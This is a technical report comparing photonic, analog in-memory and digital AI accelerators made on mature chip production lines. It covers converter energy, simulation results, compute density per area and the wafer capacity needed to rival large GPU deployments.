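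In physical terms, ordinary DRAM can do much of what HBM does if it is attached by hybrid bonding, which provides so many connections that each can be slow. HBM4 sends data through 2,048 pins per stack, so each pin has to be very fast, up to 13 billion bits a second in Samsung's version. With 100,000 hybrid-bonded connections, a bandwidth of 6.4 trillion bytes a second requires only about half a billion bits a second from each. The short distance also saves energy.

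The performance claim had weaker support. Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* reports 120 trillion operations a second (TFLOPS) for the design, and TweakTown's *China says its homegrown 14nm chips rival NVIDIA's 4nm chips* gives its efficiency as 2 TFLOPS per watt. Neither report states the number format, but if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, the proposed chip would have about an eighth of the speed of Nvidia's H100, which reaches about 990 TFLOPS at that precision. Tom's Hardware also found no evidence at the time that the chip existed.

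Wei's start-up, Dongfang Suanxin, has since unveiled one, the DF1000. TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) lists its speed as 520 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, about 53 percent of an H100's. Its memory bandwidth of 6.4 trillion bytes a second is a third higher than the Nvidia H200's and 60 percent higher than the Huawei Ascend 950DT's. In July 2026 the company said the chip was ready for mass production and would ship by the end of the year. The DF1000 figures are the company's specifications, not independent measurements. High bandwidth is also of limited use if the stacked DRAM is too small to hold a large model.

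The 14 nm process uses FinFETs, so a mature line could not make this chip, but the process doesn't need EUV. Mujtaba (2026), in *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech*, reports that the company claims its connections are less than a micrometre apart. The company also sells whole systems, which range from servers with eight accelerators to clusters with 128, according to 快科技's *全球首款！国产3D AI芯片发布* (2026).

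Yield is a weakness of the DF1000. 快科技 says the chip is made by bonding whole wafers, so a good logic die can be paired with a faulty memory die. If 80 percent of the dies on each of two wafers are good, only 64 percent of the pairs will be, even with perfect bonding. Bonding individual dies that have already passed testing avoids this but requires more handling. Wei acknowledged that stacking often lowers yields, and called limited access to advanced nodes the ultimate ceiling on performance. His company still plans a chip to surpass Nvidia's H200 in late 2026 and one to compete with the B300 in late 2027.

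Companies outside China are developing similar products. The American firm d-Matrix and Taiwan's Alchip are working on a data-centre accelerator with stacked DRAM, according to eeNews Europe's *3D DRAM breakthrough promises major AI inference performance gains*. Downing (2026) reports in *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* that PieceMakers, a Taiwanese memory designer, expects its DRAM for bonding directly to processors to ship in 2027.

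Advanced packaging therefore makes old production lines more useful for digital chips as well as photonic ones. The DF1000's claimed speed is about eight times that of Lightmatter's processor, whose control chips come from a process of roughly the same generation. This compares a company's specification with a research device, and doesn't account for power or silicon area. Still, a manufacturer with 14 nm wafers and a hybrid bonding line currently has more reason to stack memory on digital logic than to stack photonics on it.

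## What simulations show about converters and control logic

Packaging can put the optics right against the control chip, but data still has to pass through converters in each direction. These converters use much of the power in photonic and analog processors, and they work alongside digital circuits that run better on newer nodes. Few complete processors exist to measure, so most estimates of power use come from simulation.

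### The path of one number

Suppose a layer of a neural network receives the input 64 on a scale from 0 to 255. The processor fetches it from memory as eight bits, and a DAC with a range of 1 volt turns it into about 0.25 volts. In a photonic chip, this voltage makes a modulator pass about a quarter of a laser beam. The array dims the light again according to the weight, so a weight of 0.5 leaves about an eighth of the original brightness, ignoring losses. A detector adds up all the light that reaches an output by converting it into a current.

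That current is tiny. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimate that it has to vary by about 75 microamperes to stand out clearly from the noise at 10 billion samples a second. An amplifier turns it into a voltage large enough for the ADC to read, and ordinary logic does the remaining processing. In an analog memory array, the 0.25 volts goes onto a word line, a wire that runs along a row of cells, and the cells replace the modulator, the optical array and the detector.

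| Step | Photonic chip | Analog in-memory chip | Ordinary digital logic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the input | Digital memory | Digital memory | Yes |
| Convert it to a voltage | DAC | DAC | No |
| Apply it to the array | Modulator | Word line | No |
| Multiply and add | Optical array and detectors | Memory cells and shared wires | No |
| Strengthen the result | Amplifier | Current or charge readout | No |
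| Convert it to bits | ADC | ADC | Partly |
| Add partial sums | Adders | Adders | Yes |
| Apply a non-linear function | Processor | Processor | Yes |
| Store the output | Digital memory | Digital memory | Yes |

Partial sums arise because a layer usually has more inputs than the array. A sum over 4,096 inputs takes 64 passes through a 64-input array, and digital adders combine the results. The non-linear function may be as simple as replacing negative numbers with zero. Digital circuits also time the signals, load the weights and correct for drift.

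### What precision costs

Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, estimate converter power with a standard rule:

P = FoM × 2^b × f

Here b is the number of bits, f is the number of samples per second, and FoM, the figure of merit, is the energy per conversion step. Each extra bit doubles both the number of levels a converter can distinguish and the power it uses.

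Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues use published chips to derive figures of merit of about 16 femtojoules for DACs and 50 femtojoules for ADCs at 10 billion samples a second. The table uses these figures at 5 GHz, a common clock speed in photonic simulations.

| Bits | Levels | One DAC | One ADC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1.3 mW | 4 mW |
| 6 | 64 | 5.1 mW | 16 mW |
| 8 | 256 | 20.5 mW | 64 mW |

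The ADC figures are probably somewhat high, because slower ADCs use less energy per step, about 15 femtojoules at 1 billion samples a second. At high precision, however, the doubling rule underestimates power. Once thermal noise becomes the limit, each extra bit roughly quadruples the power needed, according to *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026).

A converter's stated number of bits can also overstate its precision. The University of Macau's *Research Report 2017 2020* (2021) describes an 8-bit ADC with a signal 40.1 decibels above its noise and distortion. This matches an ideal converter of about 6.4 bits, so the ADC reliably distinguishes about 80 levels rather than the 256 expected from 8 bits.

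### Spreading the cost over an array

An array with N inputs and N outputs performs N² MACs per pass but needs only N DACs and N ADCs. Each conversion therefore serves N MACs, and doubling N halves the conversion energy per MAC.

With the 8-bit figures above and a 30-milliwatt amplifier at each output, one input and one output together use about 115 milliwatts. An 8 × 8 array would use 0.9 watts for its converters and amplifiers and perform 0.64 TOPS, or about 0.7 TOPS per watt. A 64 × 64 array would use 7.3 watts for 41 TOPS, or 5.6 TOPS per watt. That is about as efficient as Nvidia's H200 when the H200 can skip zeros, but the photonic total doesn't include lasers, memory or control logic. At 4 bits, the 64 × 64 array could reach 18 TOPS per watt, and the amplifiers would use more power than the converters.

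Designers can also add up more results before converting them. *Toward Large-Scale Photonics-Empowered AI Systems* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called TeMPO that collects charge on a capacitor for about 60 cycles before the ADC reads it, so the ADC can run at a sixtieth of the speed. In simulation, TeMPO reaches 22.3 TOPS per watt.

However, adding more values before each conversion requires a more precise ADC. *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design* (Andrulis, Chen and colleagues, 2024) simulated four versions of an analog in-memory chip, which added 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 values before conversion and used 6-, 7-, 8- and 9-bit ADCs respectively. Large layers used the least ADC energy with large sums. Small layers had too few values to fill those sums, so they wasted energy on the more precise ADCs. Over the whole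 ResNet-18 image network, the 512- and 2,048-value designs used the least energy.

Sharing one ADC among many outputs saves area but slows readout. *Hybrid Photonic-digital Accelerator for Attention Mechanism* (2025) criticises a photonic design with a single ADC for 1,024 outputs. Even at 10 billion samples a second, that ADC would need about 102 nanoseconds to read all of them, or 512 cycles at 5 GHz, and the optics would be idle for most of that time.

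### The SimPhony comparison

Zhu and colleagues compared three photonic designs using SimPhony, an open-source simulator that two of them helped to build (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *SimPhony*). The user describes the smallest repeating circuit, such as a unit that multiplies two vectors, and the rules for copying it across a chip. SimPhony counts the devices, looks up their power and size in a library based largely on measurements, and estimates the layout. It converts the network's layers into matrix multiplications and schedules them across cores, wavelengths and clock cycles. Its memory model has four levels, from HBM down to small registers, and includes enough on-chip memory blocks that the cores never wait for data.

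The simulator also finds the path with the greatest optical loss and calculates the laser power it requires. Without a small correction for modulators that never go fully dark, the formula is

P_laser = 10^((S + L)/10) × 2^b / η

S is the signal the detector needs, in decibels relative to 1 milliwatt, L is the loss in decibels, and η is the share of electrical power that the laser turns into light. The required laser power doubles with every 3 decibels of loss and with every extra bit.

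Zhu and colleagues gave each design eight 8 × 8 cores, 12 wavelengths, 8-bit numbers and a 5 GHz clock. The designs differ in how they hold the weights:

- A mesh of Mach-Zehnder interferometers splits and recombines light in many stages. Its settings represent a whole matrix and change slowly.
- A microring weight bank uses a tunable ring for each wavelength. Because it computes with brightness, which can't be negative, it needs extra passes or extra hardware for signed numbers.
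- A time-multiplexed crossbar encodes both matrices with fast modulators and shares each signal among many multiplying units.

The first test was a fixed-weight layer that multiplies four 512-number input vectors by a 512 × 1,024 matrix. The second was the part of attention that compares four query vectors with 1,024 keys. Each takes about 2.1 million MACs, but the network computes the queries and keys as it runs, so this second step has no trained weights to load in advance.

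The interferometer mesh couldn't run the attention test because calculating the settings for even a 12 × 12 matrix takes about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, or 7.5 million cycles at 5 GHz. The microring bank could run it, but converters, data movement and control made up much of its energy use, and they used more energy when the data changed often. The crossbar did best and was competitive with Nvidia's A100 on a combination of energy efficiency and compute density. It was also more energy-efficient than the newer B200.

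Zhu and colleagues then varied the size, precision and speed of a single core on the fixed-weight layer. Conversion into light, mainly the DACs and modulators, used the most energy throughout, ahead of lasers and data movement. Larger cores and more wavelengths improved efficiency, while increases in clock speed brought diminishing gains. Energy use rose so steeply with precision that Zhu and colleagues call the effect a "precision wall".

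In the simulations in *Lightening-Transformer* (2023), which introduced the crossbar, DACs used over half of the crossbar chip's power at 8 bits. On a fixed-weight layer, lasers used over 75 percent of an interferometer mesh's energy. Keeping the microrings at the right wavelength took over 40 percent of the weight bank's energy on both kinds of task. The laser result differs from the later ranking, in which conversion comes first for every design. Optical loss compounds at each stage of a mesh, so the laser share depends heavily on the assumed mesh size and loss per interferometer.

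Memory's small share also needs to be read with caution, because the 512 × 1,024 matrix takes up only half a megabyte at 8 bits and fits in on-chip memory. A large language model has to fetch most of its weights from outside the chip, so memory would take a larger share.

Much of the crossbar's lead over the B200 also depends on low precision. The larger version in *Lightening-Transformer* has 16 cores that each perform 1,728 MACs per cycle, for a peak of about 276 TOPS. At 4 bits, it uses 28 watts and reaches 9.9 TOPS per watt. At 8 bits, it uses 96 watts and reaches about 2.9 TOPS per watt, compared with about 2.8 for an H200 that doesn't skip zeros.

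The simulated crossbar also fails the complete-system test because it uses converters from 14 and 16 nm processes, a 14 nm memory model, and HBM that supplies more than a terabyte per second. An old fabrication line could make the optics, but this version of the system would still need FinFETs and HBM.

### Many small photonic tiles

Larger arrays need fewer conversions per operation but lose more light. Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir (2026), in *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators*, avoid large arrays by simulating 64 to 1,024 separate tiles, each a 4 × 4 array. They estimate that a 16 × 16 interferometer mesh loses about 6.5 decibels in the interferometers and another 12 in splitting the light. The total of about 18.5 decibels is near the top of the 15 to 20 decibel range they consider the practical limit. The limit on array size depends on the design, since PACE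 has a 64 × 64 array and Lightmatter's processor has 128 × 128 arrays.

The arrangement of the tiles strongly affected how much they were used. On the game-playing network AlphaGo Zero, 512 tiles were busy 87 percent of the time in a 16 × 32 grid but only 14 percent of the time in a single line, because the line reused data poorly. Idle time wastes energy in photonics because the lasers stay on. Larger systems were also harder to keep busy. An eightfold increase in tiles, from 128 to 1,024, made the image network GoogLeNet only 4.8 times as fast.

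Jahannia and colleagues make more favorable assumptions about data movement than SimPhony does. They model links between chips as ideal, with a constant delay, and memory as an abstract interface that omits the details of moving data between electronics and optics. Their assumptions about tile size and wavelengths are stricter, with small tiles and only one wavelength in the main simulation.

Even with these assumptions, the photonic system used 47.2 femtojoules per operation, more than the digital system's 34.2 but less than the analog system's 149.2. With idle time accounted for, the photonic and digital systems were nearly tied, at 18.5 and 17.8 TOPS per watt respectively on AlphaGo Zero and 12.7 and 12.5 on ResNet-18.

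The digital figure comes from a 28 nm chip, so this is one of the few comparisons close to the same-line test. The comparison uses the chip's efficiency with 16-bit numbers, 29.2 trillion operations a second per watt. With 8-bit numbers, the same chip reaches 36.5 trillion, which would put it ahead.

Jahannia and colleagues emphasise throughput, and the photonic system's is 11.3 times that of the digital array at the same clock speed. Most of that lead comes from having eight times as many multipliers, with 8,192 (512 tiles of 16) against the digital array's 1,024. The remaining factor of about 1.4 comes from keeping its multipliers in use more of the time.

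### How far to trust the models

A simulation can show which part of a design uses the most energy and whether a proposed improvement targets that part. If a design performs worse than a digital chip even when simulated with ideal links and good components, a real version is unlikely to do better without a different architecture or better parts. A favourable result is weaker evidence, because it holds only if the model includes every important overhead.

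SimPhony's developers checked it against earlier simulations because in 2024 they had no measurements of a complete multi-core photonic AI chip. Agreement between simulations shows that the new program handles the same assumptions consistently, but not that the assumptions are right. SimPhony also sends non-linear functions to electronic processors and leaves out the resources those processors use. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such simulators treat stray heat, manufacturing variation and drifting wavelengths only approximately.

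The choice of components can change a simulation's result by a large factor. *Lightening-Transformer* uses a 3-milliwatt amplifier and an ADC that draws 14.8 milliwatts at 10 billion samples a second, or about 7.4 at half that speed. At the lower speed, the two parts together draw about 10.4 milliwatts. The assumptions of Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues imply about 94 milliwatts for the same two parts, or nine times as much. *Lightening-Transformer* also assumes that lasers turn 20 percent of their electricity into light, compared with about 9 percent for lasers attached to silicon in the other study.

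Area estimates are also sensitive to layout. In one SimPhony test, adding up the device areas without arranging the devices on a chip underestimated a circuit's area by 72 percent.

Lightmatter's finished processor reaches 0.82 TOPS per watt in its 16-bit block format, compared with 22.3 for TeMPO in simulation. The two differ in design and number format, so the gap doesn't measure the simulation's error, but no working photonic processor has yet reached an efficiency like TeMPO's.

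### Moving the control chip to an older node

Digital logic gains more from a new node than analog circuits do. A digital gate tolerates noise, so engineers can make it smaller and lower its voltage, which cuts the energy of each switching operation. An ADC has to store a voltage precisely on a capacitor. Smaller capacitors have more thermal noise, and halving the noise voltage takes four times the capacitance. Lower supply voltages also reduce the spacing between the voltage levels the ADC must distinguish. Small transistors vary more, so designers have to keep some of them large or add circuits that correct the differences.

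Andrulis and colleagues fitted a model to Boris Murmann's survey of analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) published from 1997 to 2023. In the model, an ADC's area is proportional to the node number at a given speed and energy per conversion, so a 65 nm converter takes up 13 times the area of a 5 nm one. If digital circuits shrank by that ratio in both length and width, their area would fall by a factor of 169. Node names exaggerate the real shrinkage, but converters still clearly shrink less than digital circuits. The model is only a rough guide to any one chip, since ADCs with the same node, speed and precision can differ by orders of magnitude.

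Energy is harder to compare across nodes because designers often use better transistors to gain speed. At 10 billion samples a second, the University of Macau's 65 nm ADC uses 5.1 picojoules per sample, while the 14 nm one in *Lightening-Transformer* uses 1.5. A 5 nm ADC from imec uses 2.2 picojoules, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec unveils 7 bit, 175GS/s massively time-interleaved slope-ADC* (2026), but it takes 175 billion samples a second. Photonic processors at 5 GHz don't need that speed, and mature nodes are fast enough for them, as *A 40GS/s 8bit Time-Interleaved Time-Domain ADC* shows with a 28 nm chip.

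These figures allow a rough estimate of how much more energy and area a control chip would need at 28 nm than at 12 nm. Part of the difference between the 65 and 14 nm ADCs comes from their effective precision. Per effective level, the 65 nm ADC uses about 2.5 times as much energy, 61.5 femtojoules compared with 25. If energy changes smoothly with the node, moving from 12 to 28 nm would raise converter energy by a factor of about 1.6 to 2. The area model then implies that the converters would be 2.7 to 2.9 times as large. For digital logic, it is reasonable to assume that both energy and area would be two to three times as large.

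PACE's control chip shows that a 28 nm design can work, but Lightmatter's processor would have to change drastically to move to 28 nm. Its two 12 nm control chips have about 25 billion transistors each. At the density of Intel's 14 nm Loihi, each chip would measure about 700 mm². At 28 nm, each would need 1,400 to 2,100 mm², which is too large for a single die, so Lightmatter would have to use at least four control chips or remove much of the logic. If the control chips use nearly all of the processor's 78 watts, the 28 nm version would draw roughly 125 to 235 watts for the same work, and its efficiency would fall to 0.3–0.5 TOPS per watt.

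A digital accelerator would also lose efficiency at 28 nm, probably more than the converters would. This is an argument for making analog and photonic hardware on mature lines. The argument is strongest for designs with wide arrays, low precision and little supporting logic. Lightmatter's processor has so much digital logic that most of its efficiency loss at 28 nm would probably come from that logic.

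## How much computation fits on a given area of mature-node silicon

An old fab can compensate for weak chips by making more of them, but only up to the number of wafers it can process. The computing power it can supply therefore depends on compute density, the number of operations per second per square millimetre of chip. Photonic processors have so far had lower compute density than digital chips from mature lines, mainly because optical parts are large and don't shrink from one node to the next.

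### Why optical parts stay large

Zhu and colleagues estimate that modern chips have roughly 100 million transistors per square millimetre. Lightmatter's processor has about a million photonic components on 1,400 mm² of photonic silicon, or about 700 per square millimetre. The wavelength of the light sets the width of a waveguide, but bends and phase shifters are much larger than that width.

Light escapes from a waveguide that bends too sharply. According to Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, silicon waveguides can bend with a radius as small as 3 µm, but designers usually make microrings larger because a longer path makes the phase easier to tune. The rings in one high-speed device have a radius of 11.3 µm, so each is about 23 µm across.

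Modulators and interferometers work by delaying light, often by as much as half a wavelength. The length this takes is

L = λ / (2 × Δn)

where λ is the wavelength in air and Δn is the change in refractive index that a voltage or heater can produce. The change is small in most materials. If it is 0.002, light of 1,550 nm needs about 390 µm to fall half a wavelength behind. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues cite compact modulators just under 500 µm long. Halving the length of a modulator roughly doubles the voltage it needs. Newer transistors run at lower voltages, so a more advanced control chip makes short modulators harder to drive.

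Zhu and colleagues argue that the number of components per unit area predicts throughput poorly, because modulators can be very fast and several wavelengths can share a waveguide. In their survey, several photonic designs have higher reported compute densities than Nvidia's GPUs. But the reported figures span orders of magnitude, largely because researchers make different assumptions and leave out different overheads.

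### What a photonic array could reach

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, who work at IBM and two German universities, applied the same assumptions to three kinds of photonic array. Inputs and outputs have 8 bits, and the signal has to be about 50 times as strong as the noise, which makes the result about as accurate as a digital calculation with 4-bit weights. For an array with N inputs and N outputs that takes f samples a second,

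operations per second = 2 × N² × f

area = N × A_interface + N² × A_weight

The interface for one input and one output (converters, amplifier, laser, modulator and detector) takes up 0.33 mm² at 1 billion samples a second and 0.46 mm² at 10 billion, based on the study's component sizes. The area of a weight depends on the design and on whether the weight needs constant power to keep its setting. Heaters and electrically controlled attenuators need constant power, but phase-change material doesn't.

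| Design | Area per weight | Largest array | Highest efficiency | Highest density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microring weight bank | 900 µm² | 100 × 100 | 15 TOPS/W | 0.5 TOPS/mm² |
| Crossbar | 500 µm² (phase-change) or 4,000 µm² (attenuator) | 100 × 100 | 0.4 TOPS/W | 2 TOPS/mm² |
| Interferometer mesh | 900 µm² (phase-change) or 2,000 µm² (heater) | 800 × 800 | 10 TOPS/W | 10 TOPS/mm² |

For example, the formulas give 20 TOPS for a 100 × 100 microring bank at 1 billion samples a second. Its weights take up 9 mm² and its interface 33 mm², so its density is about 0.48 TOPS/mm², close to the study's limit. Smaller rings would hardly increase the density because the interface takes up nearly four-fifths of the area.

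The limit on size depends on the design. In a microring bank, each input has its own wavelength, and each ring responds to a repeating series of wavelengths, so all the inputs must fit within one repeat. In silicon, a repeat is typically about 1 terahertz wide. The study allots each input a bandwidth of ten times the sampling rate, so about 100 inputs fit at 1 billion samples a second but only about 10 at 10 billion. The device with 11.3 µm rings had four rings, and the study puts its theoretical limit at 24.

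An N × N crossbar divides each input's light among all the outputs and loses more when it combines the results, so only 1/N² of the light from one input reaches a given output, or one ten-thousandth in a 100 × 100 crossbar. The signals also partly cancel, so the laser power needed per input grows with N to the power of 1.5. Doubling N also doubles the number of inputs, so total laser power increases 5.7 times. Lasers on the chip usually supply less than 100 milliwatts each.

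In an N × N interferometer mesh, light passes through up to N + 1 adjustable splitters and loses some of its power in each. The study cites a loss of 0.23 decibels for a heater-based device. At that rate, a 100 × 100 mesh would lose 23 decibels in the splitters alone, leaving half a percent of the light. An 800 × 800 mesh would lose 184 decibels and transmit practically nothing, so the highest figures in the table require far better splitters.

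Heat is another obstacle. By the study's formulas, a 100 × 100 mesh with heaters, running at 10 billion samples a second, would reach about 3 TOPS/mm², more than Nvidia's H100 reaches with 8-bit numbers. However, each heater uses 25 milliwatts, so 10,000 of them would use 250 watts on a 66 mm² device. This is more than four times the H100's power per square millimetre, before counting lasers and converters. Phase-change weights would avoid the heaters, but the study describes low-loss versions as less mature.

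The limits are projections, and the study calls its estimates optimistic. It assumes ideal passive optics and leaves out memory and digital logic. For comparison, it lists two finished chips, Lightmatter's processor at 0.047 TOPS/mm² and IBM's analog in-memory chip Hermes at 1.55 TOPS/mm². The Hermes figure applies to the chip's fast mode and implies an area of about 41 mm², which probably covers only the 64 cores. In the mode IBM used to measure accuracy, the density would be about 0.4 TOPS/mm².

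### Lightmatter's processor and a 28 nm digital chip

Lightmatter's four photonic cores each measure 14 by 24.96 mm, according to Dumé. Together they cover 1,398 mm², excluding the two control chips, and perform 65.5 TOPS, which gives the study's 0.047 TOPS/mm². The cores contain 65,536 MAC units, so each unit takes up about 21,300 µm².

That is at least five times the area of any weight in the study's table, partly because the cores contain analog electronics as well as optics. Light distributes the inputs across the array, but each weight has its own small DAC and is applied electrically at a detector. This lets the processor change weights quickly, but every MAC unit needs electronics.

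The most useful digital comparison is Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a 28 nm chip that Google began using in its data centres in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a chip with the same number of MAC units as Lightmatter's processor and no more than half the area of a 662 mm² Intel processor, so at most 331 mm². The MAC units fill a quarter of the chip, so each takes up at most 1,260 µm², a seventeenth of the area of one of Lightmatter's. The rest of the chip holds control logic, connections and 28 MB of memory, most of which Lightmatter needs separate chips to provide.

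Lightmatter's array makes 500 million passes a second, fewer than the TPU's 700 million, even though speed should be light's main advantage. At that rate, the TPU reaches 92 TOPS with 8-bit numbers and a quarter of that, 23 TOPS, with 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Node | Area counted | Number format | Peak TOPS | TOPS/mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | probably 90 nm (optics) | 1,398 mm², without control chips | 16-bit block | 65.5 | 0.047 |
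| SpiNNaker2 | 22 nm | 102 mm² | 8-bit | 4.56 | 0.045 |
| Google TPU | 28 nm | at most 331 mm² | 8-bit | 92 | at least 0.28 |
| Google TPU | 28 nm | at most 331 mm² | 16-bit integer | 23 | at least 0.07 |
| Nvidia V100 | 12 nm | 815 mm² | 16-bit floating point | 112 | 0.14 |
| Nvidia H100 | 4 nm | 814 mm² | 16-bit floating point | 990 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia H100 | 4 nm | 814 mm² | 8-bit | 1,980 | 2.4 |

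The V100's area comes from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*. Its speed of 112 TOPS comes from Techgage, which lists it under another number format, although it is the card's 16-bit rate. The H100's area comes from NVIDIA (2022), whose preliminary speeds of 1,000 and 2,000 TOPS are slightly higher than the final ones used here. All the speeds are for calculations in which the chip does not skip zeros.

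The TPU is therefore at least six times as dense as Lightmatter's processor with 8-bit numbers and 1.5 times as dense with 16-bit integers. A fair ratio probably lies between these figures, because Lightmatter's block format covers a wider range of values than plain integers, but the processor rounds the numbers to a simpler fixed-point format before the analog multiplication. Including the control chips, at the earlier estimate of about 700 mm² each, would halve Lightmatter's density to about 0.023 TOPS/mm². The 700 mm² estimate also roughly matches the area of two photonic cores, which would fit how the chips are stacked.

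Google designed, tested and deployed the TPU in 15 months, so it is unlikely to be the best that a 28 nm line can do. *Exploring the Performance Improvement of Tensor Processing Engines* (2025) found that conventional multipliers of this type work well at 28 nm up to about 1 GHz but need much more area at higher speeds. A redesigned version was still gaining area efficiency at 2 GHz. The TPU's memory was a serious weakness. It supplied only 34 GB a second, which slowed four of the six applications Google tested. A photonic processor with the same memory would have the same problem.

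### From density to wafers

Matching the peak 16-bit throughput of 100,000 H100s, the scale of a large AI data centre, would take 99 million TOPS, or about 1.5 million Lightmatter processors with 6 million photonic cores in total. A 300 mm wafer holds about 167 complete cores, so the photonic cores alone would take about 36,000 wafers if every core worked.

The same calculation for the other chips gives these totals, again assuming perfect yield. Power is the rated maximum for the digital chips and the reported consumption for Lightmatter's.

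| Hardware | Chips | Wafers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 1,600 at 4 nm | 70 MW |
| Nvidia V100 | 880,000 | 14,000 at 12 nm | 220 MW |
| Google TPU | 4.3 million | 24,000 at 28 nm | 320 MW |
| Lightmatter | 6 million cores and 3 million control chips | 36,000 optical and about 40,000 at 12 nm | 120 MW |

The control chips are a bigger problem than the optics. At an estimated 700 mm² each, they would use almost three times as many 12 nm wafers as V100s for the same peak speed. A country that can make 12 nm chips would therefore get much more computing from its wafers by making GPUs.

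Lightmatter's processor is more power-efficient, at about 0.82 TOPS per watt, compared with 0.45 for the V100 and 0.31 for the TPU with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the TPU overtakes it at 1.2 TOPS per watt. The comparison with the V100 somewhat favors Lightmatter, because the V100's 250 watts include its memory. Lightmatter's 78 watts may also exclude the electricity needed to produce 1.6 watts of laser light. If so, lasers that are 9 percent efficient would add about 18 watts per processor and raise the total to about 145 MW.

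If photonic processors were built only on mature lines, they would lose most of their power advantage. Moving their control chips to 28 nm would take two to three times as much silicon, or about 80,000 to 120,000 wafers in addition to the optical wafers. At the earlier estimate of 125 to 235 watts per processor, they would use 190 to 355 MW in total. Chips like the TPU would use about 320 MW but need at most a fifth as many wafers. A leaner photonic design might narrow the gap in wafers, since Lightmatter built a research processor and had little reason to save silicon.

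Accounting for yield would raise all these totals. If a line produces 60 percent good chips at 400 mm², about 64 percent of the photonic cores would work, and the number of optical wafers needed would rise from 36,000 to about 57,000. The actual yield of such cores is unknown, and a core can also fail because its optical parts don't match closely enough.

### How many photonic wafers there are

TrendForce's *TSMC PIC Capacity Seen Surging to 25K Wafers/Month by 2028* (2026) reports investors' estimates that TSMC's capacity for photonic chips would rise from about 500 wafers a month to 10,000 by the second quarter of 2026, 15,000 by the fourth and at least 25,000 by 2028. Making 36,000 photonic wafers would take six years at 500 a month, but less than two and a half months at 15,000.

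The new capacity is for optical links between processors, and photonic computing firms would have to compete for it. TrendForce expects Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD to be the main customers for TSMC's optical platform in 2026 and 2027. Tower's largest customers have already paid $290 million to reserve capacity, according to Semiconductor Today's *Tower signs customer contracts for $1.3bn silicon photonics revenue for 2027* (2026).

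China has less dedicated capacity but plenty of mature production it could adapt. TrendForce's *Mass Production and Capacity Expansion Accelerate* reports that the Guangzhou foundry CanSemi has completed a 300 mm silicon photonics line at 90 to 65 nm. *Development of integrated circuit sector sketched out in Guangzhou* (Zheng, 2026) reports that CanSemi is also planning a line for 40,000 wafers a month, for analog and mixed-signal chips in general. Photonics might get only a small share of that line, but the whole line could in principle process 36,000 wafers in a month.

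The lithium niobate line at CHIPX, a photonics centre of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is much smaller. MERICS's *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips* describes it as a research line with a capacity of 12,000 six-inch wafers a year. That equals the area of about 3,000 wafers of 300 mm, so making the photonic cores there would take at least 12 years, even if the design could move to lithium niobate.

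China could therefore probably make enough optical wafers if it gave them priority. But the processors would also need many control chips, and the fabs making those chips could provide more computing capacity by making digital accelerators instead.

### Ways to raise the density

Photonic chips could probably become denser than Lightmatter's. Dumé reports that the Lightmatter team believes its design could scale to 512 × 512 units on a single chip. At the present 21,300 µm² per unit, that array would cover about 5,600 mm². Fitting it on a single die of about 850 mm² would require shrinking each unit to about 3,200 µm². At today's speed, the smaller units would give the chip a density of about 0.31 TOPS/mm², roughly that of the TPU with 8-bit numbers.

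Faster clocks are the most direct improvement. If nothing else changed, Lightmatter's array would match the TPU's 8-bit density at about 3 GHz and the H100's 16-bit density at about 13 GHz. Optical devices can work at such speeds. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* reports a device that updates its weights 60 billion times a second. But the device's throughput of 0.12 TOPS corresponds to one MAC per update, so it shows the speed of a single multiplier rather than an array. The 9 × 3 crossbar cited by Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues took 2 billion samples a second. The larger arrays in Lightmatter's processor and PACE are several times slower. Faster converters also use more power and area, though their area grows much less than their speed.

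Sending many wavelengths through the same array would let it process several sets of inputs at once. Researchers have demonstrated this on a small scale. *Broadband photonic tensor core with integrated ultra-low crosstalk wavelength multiplexers* describes a chip that contains all its passive optics, including the filters that combine and separate the wavelengths. Each channel had 8-bit precision. Zhu and colleagues cite a system that used wavelength, time and space together to exceed 10 TOPS.

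Density rises less than in proportion to the number of wavelengths, because each wavelength needs its own interface of modulators, detectors and converters. By the study's figures, a 64 × 64 crossbar with electrically controlled attenuators would reach 0.22 TOPS/mm² with one wavelength at 1 billion samples a second. Eight wavelengths would allow eight times as many operations, but the interface would also be eight times as large, so density would rise only to 0.35 TOPS/mm². Adding more wavelengths could never raise it above 0.39. Larger arrays and faster sampling would raise that limit, if the lasers could supply enough light.

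A more radical approach is to shrink the modulators. The American start-up Neurophos says its modulators are 10,000 times smaller than standard ones, which is the company's own figure. If a standard modulator takes up the 0.04 mm² that the study allows, one of Neurophos's would take up about 4 µm². None of the processors described above uses modulators this small.

Small modulators would mainly help by making very large arrays possible. If each weight in the 100 × 100 microring example shrank to 4 µm², the array's density would rise only from 0.48 to about 0.61 TOPS/mm², because the interface would stay the same size. A 1,000 × 1,000 array with the same small weights could reach about 6 TOPS/mm², since each converter would serve ten times as many weights. That would be more than twice the 8-bit density of an H100, but the array would have to transmit enough light and keep a million weights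 accurate.

Diffractive chips save area by passing light through a fixed pattern that performs the multiplication. According to Zhu and colleagues, their area grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while a mesh's grows with the square of that number. The weights are generally set when the chip is made, so a new model requires a new chip. Some designs add heaters or other adjustable parts, but none yet offers fully programmable weights at scale.

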